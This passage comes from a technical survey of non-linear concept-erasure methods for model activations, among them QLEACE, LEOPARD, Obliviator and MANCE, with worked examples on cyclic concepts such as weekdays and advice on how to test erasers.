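An eraser can make the classes agree on more of their statistics instead of relying on a chosen kernel. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem behind LEACE to polynomial readers. For losses such as cross-entropy, no polynomial reader of degree N can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same averages for products of up to N coordinates. This is the equal-centroid condition when N = 1, and N = 2 also requires equal covariances.

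Their method for the second case, QLEACE, moves and reshapes each class with the smallest mean squared change. In one dimension the edit is

x_new = m̄ + (σ̄ / σ_class)(x − m_class),

where m_class and σ_class are the average and standard deviation of the class, and m̄ and σ̄ are the averages of these over all classes. With more dimensions, matrices replace the standard deviations. Like Oracle LEACE, QLEACE needs the label of every activation it edits.

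On the circle of hours, QLEACE would prevent quadratic probes from detecting the class, but higher-order probes could still detect it. Suppose each coordinate has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The class containing midnight and noon has standard deviations of about 1.00 in the first coordinate and 0.10 in the second, and the class containing 6:00 and 18:00 has the reverse. QLEACE changes all four to about 0.55. This roughly halves the distance between midnight and noon and stretches their noise in the second coordinate, so they form two narrow vertical stripes. The other class forms two horizontal stripes. The classes now have the same averages and covariances, but the average of x₁⁴ is 0.10 for midnight and noon and 0.28 for 6:00 and 18:00.

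The edit can also leave traces of the label, as Oracle LEACE can. Quirke and Belrose trained image classifiers from scratch on data they had edited with QLEACE, and used the area under the learning curve to measure how hard the classes were to learn. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, the area rose from 7.14 to 11.41 for simple feedforward networks, so the task became harder. It became easier for ConvNeXt, a more sophisticated architecture, whose area fell from 5.09 to 1.67. The network had learned to recognise traces of the separate edit for each class, an effect they call backfiring.

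They also tried applying one projection to every image, whatever its class. This can't add label information, but it removes only some of the differences in covariance. Although the method starts with LEACE, in most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE alone. They advise caution with all the quadratic methods. These tests used images and newly trained networks, so they don't show how a frozen language model would respond.

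### Spreading out each class, or choosing how much to keep

FaRM (2022) and its kernel-based successor KRaM (2023) train a network to edit the activations. They draw on rate-distortion theory, which concerns how many bits are needed to describe data to a given accuracy. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) describe these methods in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* as spreading out the activations that share a concept value, so that similarity between activations no longer reveals the value. They object that erasure has to be irreversible, but a network of this kind starts out invertible and training only brings it close to losing information.

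LEOPARD erases a concept with an orthogonal projection, which deletes some dimensions and leaves the rest, whose number the user chooses, unchanged. The projection is trained to minimize the maximum mean discrepancy between classes, a measure of how much their distributions differ. With the Gaussian kernels LEOPARD uses, this discrepancy is zero only if two classes have the same distribution. For more than two classes, the method adds up the discrepancies for all pairs, so the seven days of the week would require 21.

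LEOPARD's objective suits the circle of hours well. Suppose one class contains the whole hours from 23:00 to 1:00 and from 11:00 to 13:00, and the other contains those from 5:00 to 7:00 and from 17:00 to 19:00. Keeping only the direction halfway between the midnight-noon axis and the 6:00-18:00 axis puts both classes at the same six positions: ±0.50, ±0.71 and ±0.87. No classifier, linear or non-linear, can then recover the class, but one can still distinguish the hours around midnight from those around noon. The projection removes one bit of information, the least that perfect erasure of two equally common classes allows.

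This derivation assumes a noise-free circle, and training might not find the best direction in a real model. The result also holds only because the two-class label leaves out most of the information about the hour. A projection that erases all seven weekdays from a flat circle has to remove the whole plane, because every direction in it separates at least some of the days.

Saillenfest and Lemberger tested the method on published benchmarks for gender and race. The table gives their results for BERT activations of short biographies, with accuracy in per cent.

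| Eraser | Dimensions kept, of 768 | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| FaRM | not fixed | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | not fixed | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEOPARD | 10 | 58.8 | 53.4 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Chance | – | 53.5 | 33.5 |

Keeping more dimensions preserves the profession better but makes gender easier to recover. LEOPARD also has difficulty removing strong linear signals, because its objective doesn't directly force the class averages to match. LEOPARD alone left more gender information in 10 dimensions than LEOPARD combined with LEACE left in 150.

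The ranking of the methods depends on the measure and the concept. FaRM did best on the biographies when measured by the effort a probe needs to learn gender. On tweets, where the aim was to erase race and keep sentiment, FaRM and KRaM both lowered race accuracy to 53.7 per cent (chance is 50 per cent) and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9 per cent. LEOPARD, keeping 15 dimensions after LEACE, left race accuracy at 57.2 per cent and sentiment accuracy at 70.2 per cent. LEOPARD also needs separate classes, so Saillenfest and Lemberger recommend FaRM or KRaM for continuous concepts, which would include a position on a curve.

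### Training against every smooth reader

Akbari and colleagues aim at independence itself. Their method, Obliviator, trains a network to minimise the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n activations, the estimate is

HSIC = trace(**KHLH**) / n².

Here **K** holds the similarity of every pair of edited activations, **L** holds the similarity of every pair of labels, and **H** subtracts averages. The result is large when similar activations tend to share a label. With suitable kernels, the true HSIC is zero only if the activations and labels are independent, though an estimate near zero from a finite sample doesn't prove independence.

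Kernelized Concept Erasure applies a kernel and then erases the concept. Obliviator edits the activation first and then tests whether a kernel reader can still find the concept, as an attacker would. Each round trains a new network to lower the edited activation's dependence on the unwanted concept, measured by HSIC, while preserving its dependence on the original activation. A second step strengthens useful information without making the concept easier to read.

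Akbari and colleagues measured leakage as the highest accuracy that any of several non-linear probes reached in predicting the erased concept. Obliviator reduced leakage to chance in all their experiments. On frozen BERT activations, without labels for the useful task, the best earlier method left leakage 8 to 12 percentage points above chance. When BERT had been fine-tuned for that task and the methods could use its labels, leakage stayed 12 to 14 points above chance.

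On the biographies, Obliviator preserved profession information better in activations from Llama-3.2-1B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model than in those from BERT. When profession labels were available, fully erasing gender from DeepSeek's activations reduced profession accuracy only mildly. Akbari and colleagues take the difference between models as a sign that the loss of profession information depends partly on how a model entangles concepts, and not only on how they correlate in the world. But labels for one task only help preserve information for that task, and a language model may use the same activation for many purposes.

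### Can an edit stay on the curve and erase the position?

Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from its input, so it can't always go back into the model. Their own method, MANCE, keeps the original dimensions and tries to keep edited activations close to natural ones. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a non-linear probe for the concept and find the direction that most affects its prediction.
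2. Keep only the part of that direction along which nearby natural activations vary.
3. Take a small step, no longer than a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the classes differ most in spread. On the circle of hours, this preparation would delete both dimensions, although deleting one is enough.

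Avitan and colleagues tested 39 combinations of language model and concept, covering gender, safety and sycophancy. They allowed each erasure method to lower accuracy on a related task by up to 3 percentage points. After LEACE, a non-linear probe still scored 18.6 points above chance on average. MANCE++ stayed within the limit in 37 cases, and in those the probe scored at chance on average. Obliviator stayed within the limit in only 13 of the 39 cases according to one table, but in all 39 according to another.

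They credit the natural-activation constraint because a version without it left 9.8 points in the 30 cases it kept within the limit. But that version also replaced the distance cap with one fixed step multiplier for every activation. The multiplier applies to the activation's component along the chosen direction, so the same multiplier can move activations by very different distances. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the edits' direction from the effect of their size.

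A weekday ring poses a more basic problem for this approach. Moving along the ring changes the day without removing it, and the centre, where no day is favoured, lies off the ring. An eraser could stay on the ring by sending every activation to Monday or by choosing a random day each time. Either edit makes the activation independent of the original day, but the model would act as though the text named the new day. When a concept's value is the position on the curve, it can be impossible for an edited activation to look natural and express no value.

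MANCE may also have trouble finding the ring. The nearest neighbours of a Monday activation are probably other Mondays, so the differences among them reflect context more than the direction towards Tuesday. Avitan and colleagues tested only two-valued concepts and expect their estimate to worsen where the surface curves strongly or data are sparse.

### When other concepts share the dimensions

Deleting the whole subspace that a curve occupies avoids these difficulties if nothing outside that subspace depends on the concept. A weekday loop with three harmonics occupies six of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, so the loss is small if other concepts don't use those six.

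The sums at layer 18 are a harder case, because questions about weekdays, months and hours use the same number circles as ordinary addition. Deleting those circles to remove the total used in a weekday question would also remove the totals for months, hours and ordinary addition. Addition accuracy fell sharply when Feucht and colleagues switched off the 28 neurons that write to these circles, which suggests that deleting the circles could also greatly reduce accuracy.

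An eraser could apply the deletion only to prompts about weekdays. But it would need a reliable way to recognise those prompts, and whether it edited a prompt would reveal whether the prompt was about weekdays.

### Subtracting an estimated position

A more selective edit would subtract only the activation's position on the curve and keep the variation around it. Oracle LEACE does this using the true label. *LEACE* proves that Oracle LEACE's output is the residual from an ordinary regression of the activation on the label, plus a constant. Without the label, an edit would have to estimate the position first. No published experiment appears to have tried this on a cyclic concept, so the results below are inferences from the geometry.

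The obvious estimate comes from a circular probe, and subtracting it can fail completely. Let **y** be the activation's position in the weekday plane, measured from the centre. If the noise is equal in both directions, the best linear estimate of the day's point is β**y**, where β is the share of the variance that comes from the day. Subtracting it leaves

**y** − β**y** = (1 − β)**y**.

This shrinks the ring and the noise by the same factor. With the scatter of 0.23 ring radii that Gupta and colleagues measured, β is 0.95, so the edited ring is a twentieth of its original size. The old probe would place every activation near the centre, so the erasure would appear to have worked, but a new probe with weights 20 times larger could recover the day as well as before.

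Rounding the estimate to the nearest day and subtracting that day's centroid works much better. With the same level of scatter and days evenly spaced around the ring, rounding would pick the right day about 99 per cent of the time, so the subtraction would leave mostly noise. Contexts that move the whole ring would cause many more errors.

Errors in identifying the day can reveal it. Suppose the program gets the day from another part of the text and, one time in ten, names the following day instead. For a Monday it then subtracts Tuesday's centroid, which leaves the activation 0.87 radii from the centre in a direction unique to misread Mondays. A reader could identify the day in these cases and guess in the rest, and so be right up to 23 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent by chance. An edit that uses other text can therefore add information about the day even where the original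 activation held none.

A continuous position on a ring has a similar problem. If the estimated angle is always 10 degrees too high, subtracting the estimated point leaves a smaller ring with 17 per cent of the original radius, and the value can still be read from the angle on that ring.

### How to test an eraser

As the shrunken ring shows, an old probe can fail just because the information has changed form, so new probes have to be trained after the edit. These should come from several families, such as linear, polynomial, nearest-neighbour and neural-network probes, and the highest accuracy among them is the one to report. This matters because published results differ. On frozen BERT activations, Saillenfest and Lemberger could still predict gender with accuracy 2.9 points above chance after KRaM, while Akbari and colleagues found at least 8 points above chance after every earlier method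 they tested. Stronger probes could explain the difference, although the two groups may also have trained KRaM differently.

Probes also need enough training. In Quirke and Belrose's experiments, networks made little progress on the edited images for about 16 passes through the data, and then their error dropped sharply. Avitan and colleagues trained their test probe for at most 200 steps, stopping early if it didn't improve, so it could miss information that takes longer to learn. They used only one type of probe, and they chose the best stage of each erasure using the same test data as their reported results. With 2,400 test examples, random variation moves a probe's accuracy by about one percentage point, so picking the stage where accuracy is closest to chance makes the erasure look somewhat more complete than it is.

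For weekdays, the probes should also predict labels that the eraser did not use, such as the day's angle on the circle or whether the day falls on a weekend. If the eraser was fitted to the day's number, testing for that number alone would miss the weekday information that remains.

Tests of what survives erasure are similarly limited, because they cover only the concepts someone has labelled. Comparing each activation's nearest neighbours before and after the edit, as Saillenfest and Lemberger do, gives a broader check. Results should include accuracy on both the erased concept and the retained tasks, at several strengths of erasure, because a method can do well on one and poorly on the other.

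None of these studies of non-linear erasure put the edited activations back into a language model to see how its answers changed. For weekdays, an experimenter could erase the day at its own token from the first layer onwards, before attention copies it to other tokens, and then ask the 49 questions. Wrong answers alone would be weak evidence of erasure, because a badly damaged activation also causes them. If the erasure is complete, the model's distribution of answers to "two days from" a given day should be the same whichever day the prompt names. The model should still use the duration and answer unrelated questions normally. As a control, deleting random subspaces of the same size should leave its weekday answers largely intact.
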